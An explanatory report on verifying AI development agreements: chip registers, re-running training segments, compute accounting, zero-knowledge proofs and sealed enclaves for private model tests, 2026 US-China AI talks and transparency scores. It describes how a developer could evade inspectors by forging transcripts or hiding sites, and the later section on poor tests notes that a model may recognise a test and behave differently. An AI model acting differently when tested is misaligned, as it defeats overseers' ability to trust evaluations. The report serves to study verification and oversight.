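Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The chips are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling, so most belong to data-centre operators, who can keep track of them. Data and code are much easier to copy or hide. AI chips also come from very few factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*).

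Later proposals draw heavily on Shavit's design. He imagines a developer that would gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. The inspector might work for the developer's own government or for a foreign one. The rules could limit a model's training computation, its training data, how much of its training is reinforcement learning, or how well it does on certain tests. They could also combine these limits, for example by requiring any model with more than X operations of training in writing code to score below Y on test Z. The capability checkpoints suggested for a pacing agreement have much the same form.

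### From a list of chips to a record of their work

B would first declare its data centres and the serial number of every AI chip in them. Inspectors would then visit to look for a random sample of those chips. If B doesn't want inspectors in its buildings, it could remove the storage drives and send the chosen chips to a neutral site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests cameras and controls at the exits to make sure the chips stay in place between visits.

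The chips also have to keep a record of their work. In Shavit's design, the firmware (the basic software built into a chip) pauses the chip and copies whatever part of the model's weights is in its memory. It does this at random moments so that B can't anticipate a copy and swap in harmless weights just before it. B stores the copies, and the inspector gets only a hash of each one, a short code that in practice no other copy would produce. B also keeps a transcript of the whole training run, which consists of the data in order, the settings, and the full weights at regular intervals.

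When the inspector picks a chip, B has to produce the transcript that explains the weights recorded on it. The inspector then tests the transcript by repeating part of the training. Repeating all of it would cost as much as the original run, so the inspector chooses a few segments, starts from the weights that B saved at the beginning of each, and trains on the data that B listed. If W stands for the weights that B saved at the end of the segment and W′ for the weights that the inspector gets, the segment passes when:

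‖W − W′‖ < ε

The distance between the two sets of weights must be below a small tolerance, ε. The tolerance is needed because tiny variations in the hardware produce different weights even when the training is repeated honestly.

This would happen on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. B's data and weights would stay inside, and the inspector would learn only whether the transcript was genuine and whether the training followed the rules.

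Inspectors also have to look for sites that B left off its list. Shavit would follow every new chip from the factory to its owner, so that whoever last held a missing chip would have to account for it. Scher and Thiergart also think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which probably contain no AI chips, and a secret AI site could look like any of them. A search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, especially if intelligence agencies studied power grids and had human sources. The first list of AI chips would have gaps, because millions were already in use by 2024 with no central record of where they were.

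Shavit would treat B's refusal to cooperate at any stage as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor might. The dispute over Iraq's palaces shows how badly wrong that inference can be when a country has other secrets to protect.

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose that 1 percent of the segments in B's transcript are false, and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. A single random check finds nothing 99 percent of the time, so n checks all find nothing with probability 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false segment, the inspector needs:

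1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So 299 segments are enough, and that number hardly changes with the transcript's length. If the transcript had 30,000 segments, the inspector would repeat about 1 percent of the training. Repeating 25 segments would give the 22 percent detection rate that was enough to deter cheating in the repeated game.

But B decides how much to falsify. If it can hide what it did by falsifying only 0.1 percent of the segments, the inspector needs 2,995 checks. The inspector also needs more checks if re-running doesn't expose every false segment. If it exposes only 80 percent of them, the number rises from 299 to 373.

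False alarms are a problem here too. If an honest segment falls outside the tolerance once in a thousand times, 299 checks on an honest developer will produce at least one false alarm 26 percent of the time. If the cause is random noise, the inspector could clear up most of these by repeating any segment that failed.

The inspector must pick a chip that took part in the forbidden run before getting as far as a transcript. Suppose the run used 3.8 percent of a developer's 100,000 chips for a month, and each chip copied its weights once every ten days on average. Each chip in the run then had a 1 − e⁻³, or 95 percent, chance of making at least one copy. An inspector who checks one chip at random therefore has a 0.038 × 0.95, or about 3.6 percent, chance of exposing the run. Checking 63 chips a month, or about 770 a year, gives a 90 percent chance of catching it.

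This example matches a case in Shavit's paper, a run of about 10²⁵ operations on Nvidia's H100 chips. His other cases show that larger runs take far fewer inspections to catch. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, a model from 2020, would take about 24,300 inspections a year, equal to nearly a quarter of the developer's chips. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations would take only 60, because it uses so many chips that the inspector soon comes across one.

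Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for runs of 10²⁵ operations. He assumed that there were ten million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, and that each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year. That would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

These figures are for runs of at least twice the permitted size. A copy of the weights made before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. An inspector can catch smaller violations by setting the threshold below twice the limit and checking more chips.

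### Could B have trained a sixth model?

Re-running segments can confirm that B did the training it declared. To rule out secret training, inspectors also have to show that B had too little chip time left over for it, an approach called compute accounting.

Suppose B has 100,000 H100 chips, which provide 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter. Inspectors confirm that declared work used 8.1 million of them, leaving 900,000 unexplained. By Shavit's figures, training a model with 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.5 million chip-days even if every chip runs at full speed. B therefore can't have trained such a model with the unexplained chip-days, but it could have trained seven models with 10²⁵ operations each, since each takes about 115,000 chip-days.

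Even this conclusion depends on B describing its declared work honestly. If B could have finished that work in 10 percent less time than it claimed, it had another 810,000 chip-days to spare, which together with the unexplained time is more than enough for the larger model. Inspectors would therefore need to know how quickly each job should run on the machines used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open research problem. B could also spread the secret run over several quarters or use chips at an undeclared site.

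Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat would look for the weakest part of the system. Suppose re-running catches 95 percent of false transcripts, but searches find only 20 percent of secret sites. B would then use a secret site and have a 20 percent chance of being caught. More re-running would not help, so an inspector should spend any extra money on the searches.

### Plans for a cheat with billions to spend

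A company might cheat if it were cheap and easy, but a government could do much more, such as tampering with chips during manufacture or threatening employees who might talk. Scher and Thiergart design for a state that spends billions of dollars on AI and may spend billions more on evading inspection. They want verification to make violations much harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They also make the very favourable assumption that governments badly want an agreement, with worldwide determination like that of the United States after 11 September 2001.

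They consider three things that countries might want to verify:

- where each other's AI chips are
- that known chips are not carrying out a training run above an agreed size
- that test results come from the model a country says it tested

Countries could start visiting sites and counting chips immediately if they let one another's inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart expect a register of chip owners and locations to take less than a year. They expect secure chips that can report their own location to be at least two years away, and it would take more than another year for these to make up most of the chips in use. Attaching a small secure processor to existing chips would be faster. They estimate that the processor would take one to two years to develop and a year to manufacture and fit.

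Overall, they believe that countries could verify many kinds of agreement very soon if necessary. They say the vast majority of the methods they describe still need years of research, but they think inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. However, a country that admits inspectors to every data centre reveals more than one that relies on a sealed device, so rivals would find the quickest form of verification the hardest to accept.

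Baker and colleagues cover a broader range of rules. Their framework applies to any measurable rule about the models, data or code involved when someone uses thousands of AI chips for several months. One rule might require a government to test every frontier model for its ability to help with weapons of mass destruction before wide release. They too assume a state determined to hide its violations. Their study, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not gone through peer review, draws on 18 interviews with experts and proposes six largely independent layers of verification:

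| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity | A state may have tampered with the chips |
| Taps on network cables | Data passing between chips does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Power use does not fit the declared work | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
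| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports it | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts contradict one another | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal it | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Several weak layers could be effective together. If, hypothetically, each of the six layers independently caught 30 percent of violations, only about 12 percent would escape all six. But real layers would sometimes fail together. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

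The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think the three technical layers could be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress, although they could sketch a plausible answer to every problem they identified. Human sources can be decisive, as the Soviet and Iraqi defectors showed, but the probability that they will reveal a violation is the hardest to estimate. Inspectors can calculate how many chips to sample, but they have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a particular engineer will speak up.

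Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and give whoever runs it a great deal of power, particularly if inspectors could switch chips off. They suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### Which parts already exist?

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed checking a transcript by re-running segments, so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves. Other researchers soon found ways to produce false transcripts that passed. Shavit notes that his problem is harder. A thief who claims someone else's model has only the finished weights, but B knows exactly how it trained its own model and might spend more on a forgery than it spent on the training.

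Shavit therefore set out what a good test should achieve. An honest transcript should nearly always pass, an inspection should take no longer than time J, and a forger who works for less than time F should not be able to rely on passing. The test is useful if J is small and F is so large that forgery isn't worthwhile. He did not have a method that provably met this standard, and left finding one to future research.

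Inspectors do have some advantages. B has to commit to its transcript before it knows which tests they will run, and they can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does. They can also ask B to register its data and settings before training starts. B then can't invent a false history that leads to the recorded weights, because it has to register before anyone knows what those weights will be. Requiring every run to start from verifiably random weights would stop B from presenting one long run as several short ones.

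Registering data in advance works for pretraining but is hard to extend to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data through its own attempts during training. Registration may therefore fail at a stage that outsiders already find hard to observe.

Baker and colleagues want to extend re-running to inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. B might declare that its chips spent a week serving customers when they were training another model. An inspector could check by running some of the declared questions again and comparing the answers. But a model may not give the same answer twice, and someone would have to keep the original questions and answers, which may contain customers' private data.

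Some of the security features that chips would need are already common, because they also protect owners against theft. H100 chips, for example, hold a secret digital key that could prove a chip's identity. A chip with such a key could also show roughly where it is by replying to signals from servers in known places. If a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal can travel faster than light. But anyone who extracted the key could have a different chip reply instead. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable state that possessed them. This is why Shavit wants inspectors to examine chips physically for signs of tampering. For the same reason, the secure processor that could be added to existing chips would come in a sealed case that might destroy the chip if opened.

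In one of the simpler proposals, inspectors could divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. They would not need to examine the model. Text can pass through a slow connection, so the chips could still serve customers. Large-scale training requires groups to exchange far more data, so the chips could not take part in it efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would need only minor changes for this, though inspectors would still need access to the site to check the cables.

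### What chip records would miss

The amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a limit that covered every dangerous model one year might miss some the next. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to carry out more inspections and monitor many more harmless projects.

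Scher and Thiergart worry that a developer could also split one large training run across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor quite small data centres. A developer could also use older chips that lack the right security features. Once it has trained a forbidden model, it can copy the weights without leaving a trace and run them on ordinary hardware. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a little extra training, may also use too little computation to detect.

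This limits how well the method can check B's promise about testing before internal use. A few engineers using a model for a few days need far less computation than training it did, so their use could easily fall within a power meter's margin of error. Chip logs or network taps might catch it, since Baker and colleagues think both could in principle account for every use of a closely guarded model, but they are also among the methods that need the most research. For this promise, relying on a witness inside B or checking its access records seems more practical. Wasil and colleagues similarly concentrate on detecting unauthorised development and leave unauthorised deployment for later work.

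A chip record also can't show whether safety work was any good. It might prove that B ran a particular test on one version of its model before a certain date, which would answer part of A's question. But the test could be too easy, or B could have ignored the result. Similarly, a country could comply fully with a limit on training operations and still build something dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

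### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China do not yet need most of this technology. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American statement said the next exchange would take place "by November" (also reported in Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while the Chinese statement said it would take place in November.

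According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He did not list verification among these aims. If China explained how it tests its models, the United States would learn about Chinese methods but would have no evidence that Chinese developers used them.

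Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also spoke about chips and trade, but that report does not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, though neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

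VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement on military AI did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The methods described here are also poorly suited to verifying it, because military systems may need only a small amount of computing power, and a record of what a chip computed would not show whether an officer had considered a recommendation or simply approved it.

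The incident channel looks more achievable. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). A likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in the other country. The victim may already have its own evidence to compare with the other government's report. If an accident stayed inside a Chinese or American laboratory, the other side would have no evidence to check the report against.

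The United States is restricting China's supply of chips instead of checking how China uses them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Shavit had hoped that verification would let the two countries agree on permitted uses and relax such controls. The controls could make verification easier in one respect, because fewer countries would have large numbers of chips to inspect. But Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may still buy because it is trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is many years behind. If China catches up, inspectors will also need access to its factories to count all the world's AI chips.

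## Technical studies: checking a model without exposing it

Chip records could show that B ran a test, but A may also want to know whether the model passed. The simplest way to find out would be for B to give an outside assessor a copy of the model, but B won't want to risk a leak of the weights. The assessor won't want to give B the test questions instead, because B could train the model on them.

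Suppose the assessor has 1,000 requests for help with breaking into computer networks, and B claims that its new model refuses at least 950 of them. Cryptography and secure chips can let B prove this without revealing the model.

### Fixing which model is meant

B can use a cryptographic commitment to fix which model it is talking about. It publishes a hash of the weights, a short code like the one inspectors would receive in Shavit's design. B can't swap in different weights without changing the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the weights.

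A short secret needs more protection than a hash alone. If the assessor published only the hash of its pass mark, a whole number from 0 to 1,000, B could hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which one matched. The assessor therefore hashes the pass mark together with a long random number, and reveals both later.

Commitments can also fix the model and the questions before a test begins. If B commits to its model and the assessor commits to its questions on Monday, the assessor can reveal the questions on Tuesday. B can't then train the model on them without changing the code, and the assessor can't switch to harder ones. But because B has seen the questions, the assessor can't safely reuse them on B's next model.

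### Proving the answers

B could still invent the answers. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about it. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind inspector holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to her. B wants to convince her that they differ without telling her which is red. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and asks B whether she did. If the balls were identical, B could only guess, and would get 20 answers right in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 right answers she can be confident that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which is red.

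For an AI model, the hidden part is the weights. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, write the computation as F(x, w), where x is public, such as the test questions, and w is private. B's software turns each step of F into conditions on whole numbers. For example, b is the rounded result of dividing a by c if there is a whole number r such that:

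2a + c = 2cb + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For example, 17 divided by 5 rounds to 3. The left side is 39 and the right side is 30 + r, so r is 9, which is within the limits. If B claimed the answer was 4, r would have to be −1, which the condition forbids. A large model's answer involves hundreds of billions of numbers, but a checker can test them together, without seeing the numbers, through a few randomly chosen combinations.

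The proof hides B's weights from the assessor, but it doesn't hide the questions from B, whose computers need them to produce the answers.

### Running the test in a sealed chip

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can protect both secrets. It is a sealed part of a chip, and the machine's owner can't read or change what is inside. The enclave signs a statement of what it ran, using a secret key that the maker gives the chip.

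B and the assessor each encrypt their file so that only the enclave can open it. The enclave runs the test and releases one line, "962 of 1,000 refused", with a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program. Anyone can check the signature with the chip maker's public key. Both files stay secret if no one breaks into the enclave and the chip maker has kept its own keys safe.

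### From toy models to 400 billion parameters

Early zero-knowledge tests of language models used very small models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that could in principle handle any standard neural network. The largest language model tested, a version of nanoGPT, had 250,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Proving a single token, a word or piece of a word, took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte file. At that rate, proving 1,000 one-token answers would take one machine 32 days. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

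Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also produced proofs of training for a small image classifier and a simple recommender system. A proof for one training step on one image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. The developer could then answer questions about its hidden data, such as whether the data contained a particular copyrighted work. An audit cost as little as $108 for the classifier and $10 for the recommender. The method hid the weights and data but revealed the model's architecture, the layout of its layers.

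Later systems were much faster. *ZKTorch* (2025) cut the proving time for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from an hour to ten minutes on the same hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives a figure for another system, zkPyTorch. Two much faster systems followed in November 2026. Solberg (2026) describes one in *Sable*. Anthropic built the other, FlashProve, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

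| System | Language model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds per run |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | About 1 second for 110 tokens |

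The researchers used different hardware and different amounts of text, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. A fairer comparison is with VerInf, an earlier system tested on the same Llama 4 model. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

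FlashProve still needs roughly 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. Proving every reply a company sends would therefore take a great deal of computing, but proving the answers in a test would not. If each of the assessor's 1,000 questions, together with its answer, came to 1,000 tokens, one H100 chip could prove them all in about two and a half hours. Checking the proofs, at about 17 seconds each, would take almost five hours on an ordinary processor.

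Sable only partly hides the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would leak them, or only 19 tests of 1,000 questions each. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

### What the enclave experiment found

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tested the sealed-chip approach on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They compressed the model to fit an Amazon enclave and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. On one, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, it scored 51.4 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip.

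The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip, and each token cost about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its price for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the slowdown came from using general-purpose processors, since the same number of processor cores without an enclave produced only 2.04 tokens a second. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on graphics chips could bring the cost down to about five times that of an ordinary run.

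### How far is this from a frontier model?

Frontier developers rarely publish their models' sizes, so outsiders can't say how much larger those models are than one with 400 billion parameters. The enclave experiment used a model with 8 billion parameters, one-fiftieth as many.

The difference in how people use the models is easier to see. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, well under a thousand words, for the question and answer together. That is enough for the assessor's short requests, but an agent that spends hours trying to break into a network may read and write hundreds of thousands of tokens. Sable has reached 16,384 tokens, but at that length about half of its work goes into attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention work grows with the square of the length, so ten times as much text needs about a hundred times as much.

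By default, FlashProve checks only one token of each reply. It can check every token at about the same speed, but against a looser standard. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic has released FlashProve as an unmaintained research project and has not announced plans to use it in its own services.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

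Even a perfect proof would cover only the model B chose to test. B could pass the test with a cautious model and give its engineers a different one. Outside evaluators already face this problem, since they can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer serves to the public.

For a released model, checking can continue after the test. B publishes the hash of the tested model, and customers can demand proof that a reply came from it. South and colleagues suggest sending the reply at once and the proof later, or proving only the replies that someone challenges. If B used another model for 1 percent of its replies, challenging 299 replies at random would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of them, by the same calculation as for the false training segments.

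An honest company might fail such a challenge because commercial services usually calculate with rounded decimals, and small differences in rounding can change a word. These services also often choose words partly at random. FlashProve instead covers a version of the model that uses whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched that version's first choice at every position. On one set of texts, the whole-number version chose a different token from the original model at 6.8 percent of positions. If each position were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout about once in 1,100 tries.

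B could avoid the mismatch by serving customers the whole-number version. Solberg tested a whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B. With one user, it ran slightly faster than a common compressed version, and with 32 users at once, it generated text at 79 percent of that version's speed. But it was somewhat worse than the original at predicting text, so B would give up some quality to be checkable.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random parts of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. Under its default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation for every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and make each proof about 6.6 times as much work. The defaults would expose a company that answered with a much cheaper model, but could miss one that changed only part of the computation. Song has tested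 the method mostly on models with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters. The lightweight scheme of March 2026 also relies on samples and takes only milliseconds, but it reveals the weights it samples.

A can learn little about B's internal deployment from any of this, because A never receives replies from B's unreleased models and so has nothing to challenge. An assessor could pick conversations at random from B's logs, but B might have left some out.

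One step in Schnabl and colleagues' design could help more. The enclave that serves users loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the audit record. If every machine at B had this lock, no engineer could use a model before it was tested, which is what B promised A. But B could run an untested model on a machine without the lock, so inspectors would still have to account for all of B's chips.

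A matching hash is also a very strict requirement, because any further training changes the hash. A company that updated its model every week would have to repeat the test each time or agree with the assessor on which changes were too small to matter. The same weights can also behave differently with other instructions, tools or safety filters, so Song's design commits the provider to its hidden instructions as well as its weights. An agreement that covered only the weights would let B test a model with its filters on and then give its engineers the same model with the filters off.

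### A correct result on a poor test

South and colleagues write that a proven result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". In the enclave experiment, the MMLU score was 51.4 percent when answers that the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong, and 57.4 percent when those answers were left out. The enclave would have signed either figure. Schnabl and colleagues have the auditor and regulator agree on the scoring program beforehand, so no one can choose the more flattering rule afterwards.

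B can also choose what to prove. It might test 20 versions of its model and publish the proof for the one that did best. That proof would be valid, but A would learn nothing about the other 19. Milgrom's salesman could also report only his best data. The assessor could limit this by entering each test in a public register before it starts, so that a missing result would be visible.

When a test measures a dangerous ability, a low score benefits developer B, so B has little reason to try hard to bring out the ability. It could allow the model too little time or leave out a tool that a real attacker would use. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Cryptographic methods cannot detect these problems, because the computation is correct in every case. MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to AI development, judges in its *Summary* of Scher and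 Thiergart's work that in 2026 AI capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

### Who trusts the chip maker?

An enclave's statement is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, everyone had to trust Amazon. Their paper also cites several known attacks on secure chips, including one that tampers with memory.

One proposal is to run the same audit on chips from several makers, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. This makes results harder to forge but secrets easier to steal. Suppose two makers' enclaves each have an independent 5 percent chance of being broken. There is then a 0.25 percent chance that both are broken, which someone would need to forge both results, and an almost 10 percent chance that at least one is broken, which is enough to steal secrets.

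Song points out that the enclave check works only on particular chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Even if it worked on those, a developer that ran its models on chips it designed would be signing the report on its own models.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the checker doesn't have to trust the chip maker but still has to trust the software. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol has the right security properties. Help Net Security explains that the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the fast everyday code all describe the same system. The time a zero-knowledge proof takes might also leak something about the model's weights. Infobae reports that Anthropic did not cover this risk in this version.

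*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits that must not depend on trusted hardware, sampling for large streams of replies, and enclaves when the parties already trust the hardware. By that standard, a full proof suits a one-off safety test of B's model better than everyday monitoring.

### Why states need more than companies do

Having to trust the chip maker is a fairly small problem for A and B. They may well buy from the same maker, which would risk its whole business if it forged a result for one of them, and both could sue it. MIRI also expects companies within one country to be less hostile, and less willing to break the law, than rival states.

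Secure chips are much harder to trust between the United States and China than between companies. Many of the leading chips come from American companies, and Beijing could suspect that Washington had obtained their keys. Washington would worry that Chinese engineers could extract a chip's key, the weakness Scher and Thiergart see in existing hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore more valuable between states than between companies, because China could check an American proof on its own computers, with software its own experts had written.

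Confirming that the tested model is the one in use is also harder between states than between companies. A company's model usually reaches customers eventually, and an assessor on site may be able to watch how staff use it before then. A government can keep a model in a military building indefinitely. A proof about a declared model would provide no evidence about a hidden one, so states would depend heavily on finding and counting each other's chips.

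Poor tests are a problem for both companies and states, but states may find it harder to agree on good ones. A serious test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon or attack a power grid may contain knowledge that a government wants to keep secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, the country whose model is being tested would see the questions. An enclave could hide them, but only if both governments trusted the chip.

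## Observed disclosure: what developers report, and how late

Frontier developers learn about one another's safety conduct mainly from what each publishes and from incidents it could not keep private. They do not yet routinely use chip records or cryptography to prove claims to one another. Researchers have scored the publications, and the incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of how long bad news can take to come out.

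### What companies leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the disclosures of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four questions concern what goes into a company's main model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it afterwards. Seven companies filled in a report, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

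The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored between 35 and 46.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two years are hard to compare because 55 of the questions were new and only nine stayed the same. As another sign of declining openness, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent. Part of the fall is explained by the researchers contacting more companies, but among the nine companies scored in both years, the number submitting reports also fell, from nine to seven.

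Some of the missing information would have helped A judge B's tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests of its model's abilities, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a good score reflected ability or memorized answers. No company published enough for outsiders to repeat its safeguard tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published those results when the model came out. Five named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks.

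Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computation their final training runs used. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on all nine questions about computing. Inspectors would need that information to work out whether developer B had enough chip time left for a sixth model.

None of the 100 questions is about when a company's staff first used a model, so B could score 100 and A would still not know whether B had kept its promise to test before staff used the model.

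### Looking for evidence of kept promises

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence only in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports.

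The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80 and Apple 13. Two scorers working separately agreed on only 76 percent of the answers, partly because the commitments were vague. One was to "empower" trust and safety teams.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure.

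The commitment to share information is the one closest to A and B's problem. Nine companies had published evidence that they shared information with other companies, and two had published evidence that they shared non-public information with the government. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-sponsored consortium, but only seven got credit for belonging to a forum that shared information about risks.

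A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. It could, for example, have protected its model weights well and said nothing about it. A high score can also mean little. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them passed automatically because they made no models that produced either.

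Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing such commitments, explaining what they have done about each part. Under the White House accord of 2026, auditors report their findings to each company's board, so anyone scoring that accord from public documents may have the same difficulty.

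### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices as well as disclosure. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They relied on public information available by 3 June 2026 and on a survey that five of the companies answered. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition, used much the same method. Scores run from 0 to 4.3:

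| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F |

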